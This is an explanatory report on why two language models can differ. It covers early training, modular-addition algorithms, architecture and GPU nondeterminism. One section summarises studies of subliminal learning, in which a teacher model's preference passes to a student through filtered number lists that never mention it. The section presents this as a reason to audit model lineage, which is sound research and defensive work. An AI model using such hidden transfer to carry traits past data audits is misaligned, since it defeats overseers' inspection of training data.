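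In the second experiment, Mutlu trained new linear probes on one hidden layer. With 500 labelled images per digit, the probes did almost equally well on both networks in a pair, with a gap of 0.09 percentage points. With 50 images per digit, the gap was 0.58 points in favour of the copies that had learned 0 to 4 first. Both networks held the information about the digits, but in one of them it was slightly harder to extract from a few examples. A team that retrains a probe for model B may therefore need more labelled data than it did for model A.

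Mutlu also tested a possible cause. ReLU silences any unit whose input is negative by setting its output to zero, and training can't adjust a silent unit on that example. Units that stay silent after early training could preserve traces of it. LeakyReLU instead multiplies negative inputs by 0.01, so training can still adjust those units. After 10,000 updates, the ReLU and LeakyReLU networks had almost the same history score, about 0.13. After 50,000, it was 0.155 with ReLU and 0.115 with LeakyReLU. The score was lower with LeakyReLU in all five pairs, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.097, paired t-test). LeakyReLU also alters training throughout the network, so the experiment only weakly supports the silent-unit explanation.

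These results come from a single author, a tiny network and one of the easiest datasets in machine learning. The experiments also lack a control pair whose early lessons differ only by a random shuffle, so we can't tell how much of the 0.139 comes from reversing the lessons and how much any small disturbance would have caused. Mutlu's networks also had no weight decay, so nothing pushed them towards the smallest-weight solution that leaves linear networks with only one layout. The study shows that the effects of early training can outlast a long period of identical training, but it doesn't estimate their size in a language model.

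### Starting weights and valleys

The possible settings of a network's weights can be pictured as points on a landscape whose height is the network's error. Training moves downhill until the network settles in a valley. Two trained networks are in the same valley if some path leads from one to the other without a climb, which researchers call *mode connectivity*. The simplest check is to average the two networks' weights and see whether the result still works.

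Two networks that share a starting point can still end in different valleys. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes Juneja and colleagues' study of 100 BERT models from McCoy and colleagues. Sorting the models by valley gave essentially the same two groups as sorting them by results on the harder test. The models that used sentence structure were in one valley, and those that relied on shared words were in another. All had begun as the same BERT, so differences in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier were enough to separate them.

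Averaging the weights of two networks that had different starting weights can fail just because their units are in a different order. In the worked example of a two-layer network, the original version and the version with swapped units both output six times the first input plus four times the second. The network made by averaging their weights outputs 4.5 times the first input plus six times the second, because averaging combines units that do different jobs. Before comparing the weights of separately trained models, a team therefore has to reorder the units of one to match the other. Copies of the same parent usually start with their units already matched.

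### A trait hidden in numbers

An experiment by Cloud and colleagues in 2025 gave striking evidence that starting weights matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats, and then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. In some cases, the student then names "cat" as its favourite animal much more often than before, although the word never appeared in its training lists. Cloud and colleagues called this *subliminal learning*.

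They also proved a theorem that explains why it can happen. According to the summary in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026), if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student either towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction.

A model with two weights shows why. Suppose that, for some unrelated input, the model's output rises by 2 for each unit added to the first weight and by 1 for each unit added to the second. Learning to love cats changes the teacher's weights by (3, −1), so its output on the unrelated input rises by 2·3 − 1 = 5. The student still has the starting weights, so its output is 5 too low. Training raises it by changing each weight in proportion to its effect, in the direction 5·(2, 1) = (10, 5). To check whether this is towards the teacher, we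 multiply the two changes entry by entry and add the results, which gives 10·3 + 5·(−1) = 25. The sum is positive, so the student has moved partly in the teacher's direction. The sum always equals the square of the gap between the two outputs, here 5², so it can't be negative.

A student with different starting weights may react differently to the same input. Suppose its output changes by −1 and 2 instead. If its output is also 5 too low, training moves its weights in the direction (−5, 10). The sum is then −5·3 + 10·(−1) = −25, so this student moves away from the teacher. The theorem covers only small steps, but it explains why the connection might depend on a shared start.

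Cloud and colleagues' simplest demonstration used two small networks, a teacher and a student, that had the same starting weights. Each had outputs for classifying digits and a few extra outputs. The teacher learned to classify digits, and its training did not use the extra outputs. The student learned only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it could then classify digits well above chance. In Madl's version of this experiment, the angle between the student's first training step and the teacher's overall change in weights predicted how much ability the student would gain, with a rank correlation of about 0.95.

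### Do the two models have to share a start?

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models, so transfer seemed to require the same starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this by changing one shared property at a time. They used the Pythia seeds and OLMo, another family of open models. They trained teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on the teachers' number lists, and measured how likely each student was to name that animal. They trained control students on number lists from a model without the preference.

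Tang and colleagues tried many combinations of models and training settings and counted the runs in which the student named the animal with a higher probability than any control did. This would rarely happen by chance in more than about 6% of runs.

| What teacher and student shared | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M: everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
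| Pythia-160M: starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia-160M: data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia-160M: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: everything (same model) | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: starting weights, but not training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: training text, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
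| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer happened in every case, so shared starting weights aren't necessary for it. But it was far stronger within a single model than between any two models. In Pythia, sharing the starting weights helped much more than sharing the data order, while in OLMo, sharing the training text helped slightly more than sharing the starting weights.

Other researchers found no transfer between different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes attempts to transfer a preference for each of three animals in both directions between OLMo and Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba. Most students named the animal no more often than before training, and the largest rise was from 11.9% to 13.2%. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a test with a skill, counting letters, instead of a preference. After training on a Qwen teacher's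 answers to unrelated questions, a student from the Nemotron family counted letters correctly 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% for a control student.

These results may be compatible with the table from Tang and colleagues, who searched many settings for the best cases. Even there, the typical rise between different models was only one to three percentage points, which an experiment with a single setting could easily miss. Tang and colleagues also measured the probability of one word directly, which is more sensitive than counting the model's answers.

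The explanation is also disputed. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a student can pick up the teacher's preference only if it has the same internal links between "loves cats" and "writes slightly different numbers". If training on similar text doesn't produce these links, only shared starting weights can. The OLMo rows suggest that similar text does produce some of them. Madl proposes another explanation for preferences that a single word expresses. Separately trained language models end up with similar relationships between the output vectors of their words, so the preference can pass to the student through the words closest to the target word. Even when Madl removed the target word from the training signal, the student's probability of producing it rose to 0.40 on average.

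Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the original weights and leaves those weights unchanged. Under the best setting they reported for Qwen's default instructions, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. When they removed the instructions that had accompanied the training examples, the share fell to 12.9%. The effect weakened when the addition was too small or too large, and vanished when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia-160M by training all the weights, so the failure in Qwen may depend on the model or the settings.

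Tang and colleagues also found that a model was a good teacher and a poor student at some points in its training, and the reverse at others. Two checkpoints from a single run can therefore behave differently in this test, even though they share their starting weights and all the data up to the earlier checkpoint.

These studies are a reason to record models' lineage in an audit, even when the training data look harmless. If B began as a copy of A and later trained on A's outputs, B may have picked up traits from A that a search of the text would never find. The risk appears much smaller if the two have different parent models, but the evidence doesn't rule it out.

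### Using the records for models A and B

GPT-2 and Pythia-160M learned from different text, so the team has no reason to expect their units to correspond or their weights to lie in the same low-loss region. But it can check how much its findings about GPT-2 depend on the seed. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten GPT-2 training runs that Karamcheti and colleagues released in 2021, in two sizes and with 600 checkpoints per run. The team could repeat its most important findings on several of these runs. If the location of a circuit or the result of a probe changes from one GPT-2 run to another, the team has little reason to expect it to hold in Pythia. If a finding is stable across GPT-2 runs but fails in Pythia, the seed is an unlikely cause, and the team should look at the data and the architecture.

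The same test is easier on model B, because its sixteen runs are public and some of them change only one thing. Repeated runs also help the team interpret every later measurement. If two seeds of Pythia-160M disagree on 30% of some set of questions, a 35% disagreement between A and B is only weak evidence that their different builds affect their answers. The comparison tools need the same check, because sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds can find different features in the same model.

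Finally, the record should include the method that found the weights. Kumar and colleagues' two skull networks differed inside because one came from breeding and the other from gradient descent. Nearly all language models are trained with some form of gradient descent, so this item will rarely distinguish A from B, but it matters when a developer has merged several models or edited weights by hand. Two runs that match on every item in the record may still diverge, because the hardware can introduce randomness of its own.

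## Checking the architecture: how design choices select different algorithms

A model's architecture, the layout of its layers and the connections between them, makes some calculations easier than others. Training two different architectures on the same task can therefore produce different algorithms. Researchers understand this best for modular addition, a task small enough that they can write out the algorithms in full.

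### Two ways to add on a clock face

On a twelve-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2, because the sum wraps around at 12. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two algorithms that small networks learn for sums like this. Both store each number *n* as a point on a circle, at an angle of 30·*n* degrees, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The coordinates of each point are the cosine and sine of its angle, which gives (−0.5, −0.87) for 8 and (−1, 0) for 6.

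The *Clock* algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had already found in small transformers, adds the two angles. It uses two formulas from trigonometry:

- cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* · cos *y* − sin *x* · sin *y*
- sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* · cos *y* + cos *x* · sin *y*

For 8 and 6, the first formula gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, and the second gives (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°, the position of 2. The network then scores each candidate answer *c* by multiplying the matching coordinates of this point and *c*'s point and adding the products. For inputs *a* and *b*, the score equals cos(30°·(*a* + *b* − *c*)). In this example, the answer 2 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.87, and 8, on the far side of the circle, gets −1.

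The Clock has to multiply a number from one input by a number from the other. Attention can do this because an attention head computes a weight from the words it compares and multiplies the numbers it copies by that weight. A ReLU layer can't do it directly because it only adds up weighted inputs and replaces negative results with zero.

The *Pizza* algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points, which requires no such multiplication. For 8 and 6, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43). It lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza. Its direction from the centre is 210°, halfway between 180° and 240°. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2.

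Doubling also removes an ambiguity. The numbers 11 and 3 add up to 2 as well, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 30°, and twice 30° is again 60°. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one straight line through the centre, so a network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on.

A ReLU layer can do the doubling approximately, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value. For 8 and 6, the first coordinate of the doubled point is 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32. The same calculation on axes turned by 45° gives the second coordinate, 0.61. The point (0.32, 0.61) is at about 63°, and the nearest number is still 2. Trained networks reduce the error by combining more units. One network that Zhong and colleagues analyzed used 44 hidden units for a single circle.

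The Pizza's score for a candidate answer is the Clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre, |cos(15°·(*a* − *b*))|. The table shows the effect on four sums.

| Sum | Clock: point after multiplying | Pizza: midpoint | Midpoint's distance from centre | Direction, doubled | Pizza's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 6 | (0.5, 0.87), at 60° | (−0.75, −0.43) | 0.87 | 210° → 60° | 2 |
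| 11 + 3 | (0.5, 0.87), at 60° | (0.43, 0.25) | 0.5 | 30° → 60° | 2 |
| 10 + 4 | (0.5, 0.87), at 60° | (0, 0) | 0 | none | none |
| 9 + 3 | (1, 0), at 0° | (0, 0) | 0 | none | none |

The Pizza fails on 9 + 3 because the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is also the centre. After averaging, the network therefore can't use this circle to distinguish the two sums, even though the first should give 0 and the second 2.

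### How networks repair the Pizza

A network can store the same numbers on several circles. On a circle with frequency *k*, consecutive numbers are *k* positions apart, so two numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another. Zhong and colleagues trained their networks on addition modulo 59, and one of them relied mainly on circles with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Two numbers that differ by 26, such as 30 and 4, are almost opposite on the circle with frequency 17, and their midpoint is only 0.03 from the centre. On the other two circles the midpoint is 0.53 and 0.34 from the centre, so the network gets the answer from those circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in this network's embeddings (the stored points), it got 32.8% of the sums right, compared with 91.4% when they kept three.

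Adding more circles of this kind would not let the network compute 9 + 3 on a twelve-hour clock. If a circle's frequency is odd, 9 and 3 are still opposite each other. If it is even, 0 and 6 land on the same point, so the network can't distinguish the correct answer, 0, from 6. An odd modulus such as 59 avoids the problem because no two numbers are exactly opposite.

Zhong and colleagues also found companion circles, which do work for 12. A companion circle doubles every number's angle, which puts 9 and 3 both at 180°. Their midpoint is then also at 180°, and the network takes the opposite direction, 0°, which is the correct answer. For 10 and 4 the doubled angle is 240°, and the opposite direction is 60°, the position of 2. The companion gives the wrong answer for pairs that are close together, like 8 and 6, but there the main circle's signal is strong and can outweigh it. By the end of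 training the companions mattered little, and removing them lowered the network's accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%.

### What switches a network from one to the other

The network with those three circles was a one-layer transformer whose attention was fixed to give both numbers equal weight. Zhong and colleagues compared it with an ordinary one-layer transformer with trainable attention, using several tests to work out which algorithm each had learned.

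Because of the Pizza's extra factor, a network that uses the Pizza should give the correct answer a score that depends on how far apart the two inputs are. *Distance irrelevance* tests for this by measuring how much those scores vary among input pairs with the same difference, relative to their variation over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference between the inputs almost determines the score. The value was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

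Another test, *gradient symmetricity*, compares how the output reacts to small changes in each input's embedding. The Pizza first adds the two embeddings, so equal changes to either have equal effects. In the Clock, the effect of changing one input depends on the value of the other. A score of 1 means the effects are identical. The fixed-attention network scored 0.99 and the ordinary one scored 0.33.

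Zhong and colleagues also kept only one circle at a time and checked which sums each network still got right. The fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs, while the ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores for each of its three circles, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

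To find out what causes the switch, Zhong and colleagues mixed fixed and learned attention in varying proportions. At a given width (the number of values the model uses to represent each number), networks with mostly fixed attention learned the Pizza, and networks with mostly learned attention learned the Clock. The switch happened over a narrow range of proportions, and wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to make it. The researchers suggest that extra width strengthens the linear layers more than attention, because each attention weight remains a single number however wide the model is. After several tries, they even got a network with ordinary attention to learn the Pizza by widening it to 1,024.

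All these networks solved every validation example, so an accuracy test couldn't have revealed the change. But the two algorithms cover only part of what networks learn. Zhong and colleagues classified only networks whose embeddings formed clean circles, which included 34% of their one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The remaining embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and the algorithms behind them are mostly unexplained.

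### One algorithm for all groups?

*Universality* is the claim that different networks trained on the same task learn the same features or circuits. Modular addition became a test case because it belongs to a larger family of tasks based on groups. A set of operations is a *group* if doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single operation in the set, and if every operation can be undone. The turns of a clock hand form a group, and so do the shuffles of a deck of cards.

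In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed a single algorithm for all such tasks, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes. In their account, a network represents each operation as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and identifies the operation that the product represents. The Clock is a special case that uses rotations of the plane. For example, multiplying the matrix for a 240° rotation by the matrix for a 180° rotation gives the matrix for a 60° rotation. Chughtai and colleagues applied the idea to modular addition and to permutations, which are shuffles of a fixed number of items.

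Stander and colleagues then examined networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and arrived at a different explanation, which uses *cosets*. For shuffles, these are sets such as "all shuffles that move the top card to third place". With five cards, 24 of the 120 shuffles do this. A network can find the answer without multiplying matrices by checking which of many such sets contain it, since only one shuffle belongs to all of those sets.

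McCracken and colleagues think the coset result refutes the claim that matrix multiplication is universal. It also shows that such claims are hard to check, because two teams studied the same kind of network and described its algorithm differently. A team that finds different algorithms in models A and B should first make sure that it used the same method to explain both.

### The claim that every solution is one algorithm

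McCracken and colleagues argue that networks trained on modular addition do share an algorithm, at a more abstract level than the Clock or the Pizza. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which is about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 meets both.

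The theorem doesn't apply directly to 59, which is prime and can't be split into smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues therefore use a looser version of the idea. On the circle with frequency 17, the numbers 0, 7, 14 and 21 are next to each other, because seven steps of 17 add up to 119, one more than two full turns of 59. A unit tuned to 0 on that circle responds strongly to 0, a little less to 7 and −7, and so on. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of neighbours an *approximate coset*. Units on another circle pick out a different set around the right answer, and the output layer combines these sets so that one number stands out.

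They also prove how many circles are enough for this if each circle has a random frequency. By their formula, five frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the correct answer scores more than 0.5 above every other answer for numbers up to 59, if each frequency adds at most 1 to a score. Nine are enough for numbers up to 5,900. The number of frequencies they found in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, whether the networks had fixed attention, learned attention or no attention.

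The theory is testable, which counts in its favour. It would be in doubt if networks had needed twice as many frequencies for a modulus twice as large. One known exception is a network with a single hidden layer and no learned embeddings, which uses all the available frequencies (29 for a modulus of 59). McCracken and colleagues found that adding a layer or learned embeddings sharply reduces the number.

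Under this claim, networks trained on modular addition still share a description. Someone who opens a new one can expect to find units with wave-like responses that fall into a handful of groups by frequency. But the algorithm doesn't determine which frequencies a network uses, and they differ between networks. Suppose network A uses frequencies 3, 17 and 44, and network B uses 5, 22 and 40. Although both follow the same abstract algorithm, a probe that reads position on A's frequency-17 circle would have nothing to read in B. A linear map can't fix this, because no weighted sum of waves with frequencies 5, 22 and 40 makes a wave of frequency 17.

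The abstract description also leaves out the Pizza's weak spot. In the single-circle test, the Pizza network failed completely at certain differences between the inputs, while the other network did not. A team that cares about where its model fails would want to know which algorithm the model uses.

### Is the Clock real?

In December 2025, the same group went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues), arguing that networks with learned attention don't use the Clock and that both of Zhong and colleagues' architectures compute the same thing in the same geometric form.

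Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues start from the response of a typical first-layer unit, which is a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b* of the same frequency. Each wave has a *phase*, the position at which it peaks. If every unit's two phases are equal, the group of units carries only the sum of the two points on the circle. This sum is the Pizza's midpoint moved twice as far from the centre, and its possible values fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the group carries both points separately, which takes four numbers instead of two. The possible values then form a *torus*, the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that under these assumptions the representation must be either the disc or the torus, and that the Clock's representation can't occur.

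They then tested which case trained networks fall into. For each architecture, they looked at a group of units that shared a frequency. In the fixed-attention and learned-attention networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, two directions explained more than 99% of the variation, as expected for a disc. In networks without attention that join the two embeddings end to end, four directions each explained about 25%, as expected for a torus. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the units' peaks fell in very similar places for fixed and learned attention (a statistical distance of 0.03, where 0 means identical) and in quite different places for the networks without attention (0.17 to 0.20).

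This is good evidence that learned attention multiplies much less than the Clock account implies. The case for "the same algorithm" is weaker, for three reasons.

Zhong and colleagues' gradient symmetricity still distinguishes the two architectures. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report a statistical distance of 0.78 between them on that measure, which they classify as very strong. They reply that the measure doesn't sort every individual network correctly, which is true, but the average difference remains. The same comparison also found that both attention architectures differ greatly from a plain network that just adds the embeddings, although their main analysis found all three nearly the same.

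Some units in the learned-attention networks also respond to the sum *a* + *b*, which takes some multiplication. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention here as a weak nonlinear step. That seems fair, and it would mean these networks mostly use the Pizza algorithm, with a little of the Clock algorithm.

The last reason is that adding the two points turns a torus into a disc, but this step can't be reversed. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues take the step as a sign that all the networks use versions of one shape. However, the disc has lost the difference between 9 + 3 and 10 + 4, and no map can restore it. A probe that reads *a* alone would work on the torus and fail on the disc.

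Zhong and colleagues' single-circle test remains the best evidence for a genuine Clock, since the ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference between the inputs. But a network could also get this pattern without any multiplication. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) constructs a ReLU network whose units have independent random phases, and proves that it solves modular addition with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of units grows. Averaging over many units with independent phases cancels any dependence on *a* − *b*. The network's scores have the same form as the Clock's, even though it only adds waves and applies ReLU. High distance irrelevance can therefore rule out a Pizza, but it doesn't prove that a network uses the Clock.

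Networks can differ even within this family of solutions. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that three weight patterns all reach perfect accuracy as the hidden layer gets wider. One uses cosine waves throughout, one uses square waves throughout, and one uses square waves in the input weights and cosine waves in the output weights. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls circular embeddings a robust regularity across many studies of the task. That fits most published work, but it is hard to reconcile with the two-thirds of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers that had no clean circles. Some of the agreement in the literature may come from researchers choosing circular networks to study.

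### The same sum in a large language model

Networks trained only on modular addition may be a poor guide to models that learn thousands of tasks at once. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a study by Feucht and colleagues of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta language model with about 8 billion parameters. The study used questions such as "What month is six months after August?", which is 8 + 6 on a twelve-hour clock. The model reused one base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours of the day, and had no separate mechanism for a cycle of twelve.

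This makes sense for a model that has to do a lot of ordinary arithmetic, since one general method takes fewer resources than several special ones. It also limits what we can infer about models A and B from the Clock and Pizza work. The toy experiments show that an architectural choice can change the algorithm without changing accuracy, but we can't predict from them which algorithms a language model will use, because those also depend on the rest of its training.

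### Images: filters against attention

For larger models, researchers mostly compare representations, since complete algorithms like the Clock are rarely available. In 2021, Raghu and colleagues published an influential comparison of two kinds of image model. A convolutional network slides small filters across a picture, so its early layers use information from only small areas. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and can use attention to relate distant patches from the first layer on. The researchers found that the transformer's representations changed much less from layer to layer than the convolutional network's, and that its early layers combined information from across the whole image.

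It is therefore risky to apply a finding such as "this feature appears a third of the way through the network" from one kind of model to the other. Relative depth may be a useful comparison between two models of the same type, but a convolutional network needs many layers to combine information from distant parts of the input, while the transformer can do so from the first layer.

### Text: transformers against Mamba

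Mamba is a language model that uses no attention. It is a *state-space model*, which reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier word. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, compared the two kinds of model on the same text. They could match Mamba with Pythia, a transformer, token by token because both models split text in the same way.

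In the transformers, a single direction accounted for a disproportionate share of the variation between tokens, while Mamba's representations were spread much more evenly across directions. To check whether attention causes the difference, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz examined Jamba2, which alternates between attention and Mamba layers. Its representations became more concentrated along one direction after each attention layer, and the Mamba layers that followed gradually spread them out again. Because the effect came and went within a single model, attention is a much more likely cause than a difference in training data.

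At a smaller scale, the models' representations were similar. For each of 10,000 tokens, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found the ten tokens with the most similar representations in each model and counted how many appeared in both lists. This overlap, called mutual nearest neighbours, was high between Mamba and Pythia at similar depths. They also used CKA, after rescaling every direction to have equal variation so that the transformers' dominant direction would not outweigh the others. CKA was low across general text but much higher within a single kind of fact, such as people's occupations.

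Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also tested how much room each model needs for its information by passing each layer's activations through a narrow bottleneck and measuring how far the model's predictions changed. The changes were similar in both models at every width they tried, except at Mamba's last layer, which was much more sensitive. Probes limited to a few dimensions read facts about equally well from both. Removing the strongest directions also hurt both about equally, so the transformers' dominant direction does not seem to hold an unusual amount of factual information.

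The neighbourhoods form early. About 4% of the way through training, Pythia's neighbourhoods already resembled the finished Mamba's about as much as they resembled those of the final Pythia. Pythia's overall shape took longer to settle, about a quarter of training.

Other studies have found similar results. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz report that Wang and colleagues, in work first released in 2024, used sparse autoencoders and found that Mamba and transformers learn very similar sets of interpretable features. Fu and colleagues reported in 2026 that both kinds of model develop matching, wave-like representations of numbers. In modular addition, architectures also share wave-like representations but combine them differently.

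None of this shows that the two kinds of model compute their answers in the same way. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz point out that a probe can find information that the model never uses, and they don't examine the running summary that Mamba uses to carry information from word to word. A circuit that depends on a particular attention head can't have an exact counterpart in a model without attention heads, though a list of features is much more likely to carry over.

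### Differences that exist before training

Some differences between architectures exist before training. A network with random weights already gives similar outputs for similar inputs, but which inputs count as similar depends on how its layers combine pixels or words. Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić measured this in October 2026, in *To Align or Not To Align*, by counting how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours were the same in different untrained models. The table gives the shares of neighbours that matched.

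| Comparison | Image models | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Two untrained models from the same family | 0.72 to 0.89 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Two untrained models from different families | about 0.54 on average | about 0.35 |
| A trained model and an untrained one | 0.09 to 0.28 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

Two untrained copies of the same image architecture have different random weights, but most of an image's nearest neighbours are the same in both. The overlap is smaller between different architecture families. Training changes the neighbours so much that a trained image model shares few of them with an untrained one.

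Even so, pairs of model families that agreed more before training also agreed more afterwards. The correlation was 0.69 across 21 pairs of image-model families and 0.91 across 42 pairs of language-model families. Repeating the analysis with 20, 50 or 100 neighbours gave the same pattern.

Gröger and colleagues explain this with a theorem. If training tends to shrink the gap between two models in proportion to its initial size, then models that begin closer are more likely to end up close within a fixed amount of training. The theorem assumes that training shrinks the gap in this way, so the evidence is the correlation. That evidence has a weakness, since families that share an architecture often also share things such as training data, vocabulary or objective. The 42 pairs also come from only nine language-model families, so they are far from independent. A cleaner test would be to train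 different architectures on identical data and see whether the correlation holds.

The result fits with Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's. Training can make the neighbourhoods of very different architectures more similar while leaving some trace of their initial differences. Gröger and colleagues also argue that the training objective limits how similar the neighbourhoods can become, even with a good start. A model that learns to reconstruct hidden parts of an image and one that learns to match images with captions will place different images near each other, even if their architectures are identical.

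### Comparing the architectures of A and B

GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M both have 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and both represent each token with 768 numbers, but they differ in details that specification sheets often omit. GPT-2 adds a learned signal for each position to the token's embedding, while Pythia rotates its queries and keys by an amount that depends on position. Each layer also has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In GPT-2 it receives the output of that layer's attention, while in Pythia it runs in parallel with attention on the same input.

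That last difference can change which layers a circuit occupies. If a computation needs attention first and a feed-forward step second, GPT-2 can do both in one layer, but Pythia needs two. The team should therefore search neighbouring layers before concluding that B lacks a part. It should also record the activation function, the width and whether the feed-forward part is dense or a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks.

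Sun and Toneva found low congruity between the two model families on the John-and-Mary task, as we would expect if details like these matter. But the families also learned from different text, so the result can't show that these details matter. Zhong and colleagues' experiment suggests a way to find out. The team could train two small models on the same data with the same seed, varying only one design choice, such as whether attention and feed-forward steps run in sequence or side by side, and check whether the most important circuit appears in both. Models of the smallest Pythia size should take little enough compute for this, although a result at that size may not hold for larger models.

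In such a comparison, the team should record how far the correct answer's score exceeds the next-highest score and look for groups of inputs where that lead shrinks. In a Pizza, the lead almost vanishes when the inputs are nearly opposite on one of its circles, and a small change to the weights could make the model get those cases wrong. If A and B have small leads on different inputs, they probably use different algorithms, even if both get every answer right.

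## Checking hardware and numerical software

Developers train a model on one set of chips, and users may run it on another with different software. Hardware and software can change what the model does at both stages. During training, small numerical differences change the weights, so two runs that match in every other respect can produce different models. At run time the weights stay fixed, and these differences affect only the calculations. A team that confuses the two cases may mistake a rounding effect for a difference between models.

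### Why the order of addition matters

A computer stores most numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition. Suppose it kept only three digits and had to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, then 100.4 again, which it also rounds to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

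GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, split a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different GPUs split it differently. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) show that adding 10.02, 13.1628132 and 0.2 in a different order can change the total in a 32-bit format that GPUs use, though only by about 0.000002.

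Language models usually pass numbers from one step to the next in 16-bit formats, which keep fewer digits. Near this total, the 16-bit format in the example can store 23.375 and 23.390625 but nothing in between. One of the 32-bit totals is exactly halfway between them and rounds down, while the other is slightly higher and rounds up. This makes the difference between the totals about 8,000 times larger. Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* that most steps in the software they examined do their internal arithmetic in 32 bits, and that most of the error comes from rounding the results to 16 bits between steps.

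### From a rounding error to a different text

A model can give different text from the same prompt even under *greedy decoding*, where it always picks the word with the highest score. Suppose the total above is the score for "so", and the word "therefore" scores 23.375. With one order of addition, "so" scores higher, but with the other the two words tie, and software that settles ties by position in the vocabulary may pick "therefore". Every later word then depends on that choice, because the model reads the chosen word as part of the text.

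Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how often switching GPUs can change a model's top-scoring word. At each position in a text, they compared the gap between the scores of the best and second-best words with the change in that gap when the same model runs on a different GPU. The top word can change only if the change in the gap is larger than the gap itself.

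The typical gap between the scores of the best word and the runner-up was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, far too large for rounding to matter. But at about 1% of positions the gap was below 0.1, so the best word was at most about 10% more likely than the runner-up. In a standard 16-bit format, switching GPUs typically changed the gap by 0.063. About 0.6% of positions have a smaller gap than that, and about half of the changes favour the best word, so the runner-up should overtake it at roughly 0.3% of positions. At that rate, a 300-word text has a 60% chance of containing at least one such flip, and a 1,000-word text has a 95% chance.

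### Training: hardware as another random seed

Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, trained an image classifier 100 times on CIFAR-10, using one type of GPU. Fifty runs had the same seeds, and the other fifty each had different ones. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.020 with fixed seeds, which is 74% of the 0.027 with varied seeds. From this, Morin and Willetts concluded that GPU noise matters much more than the seeds.

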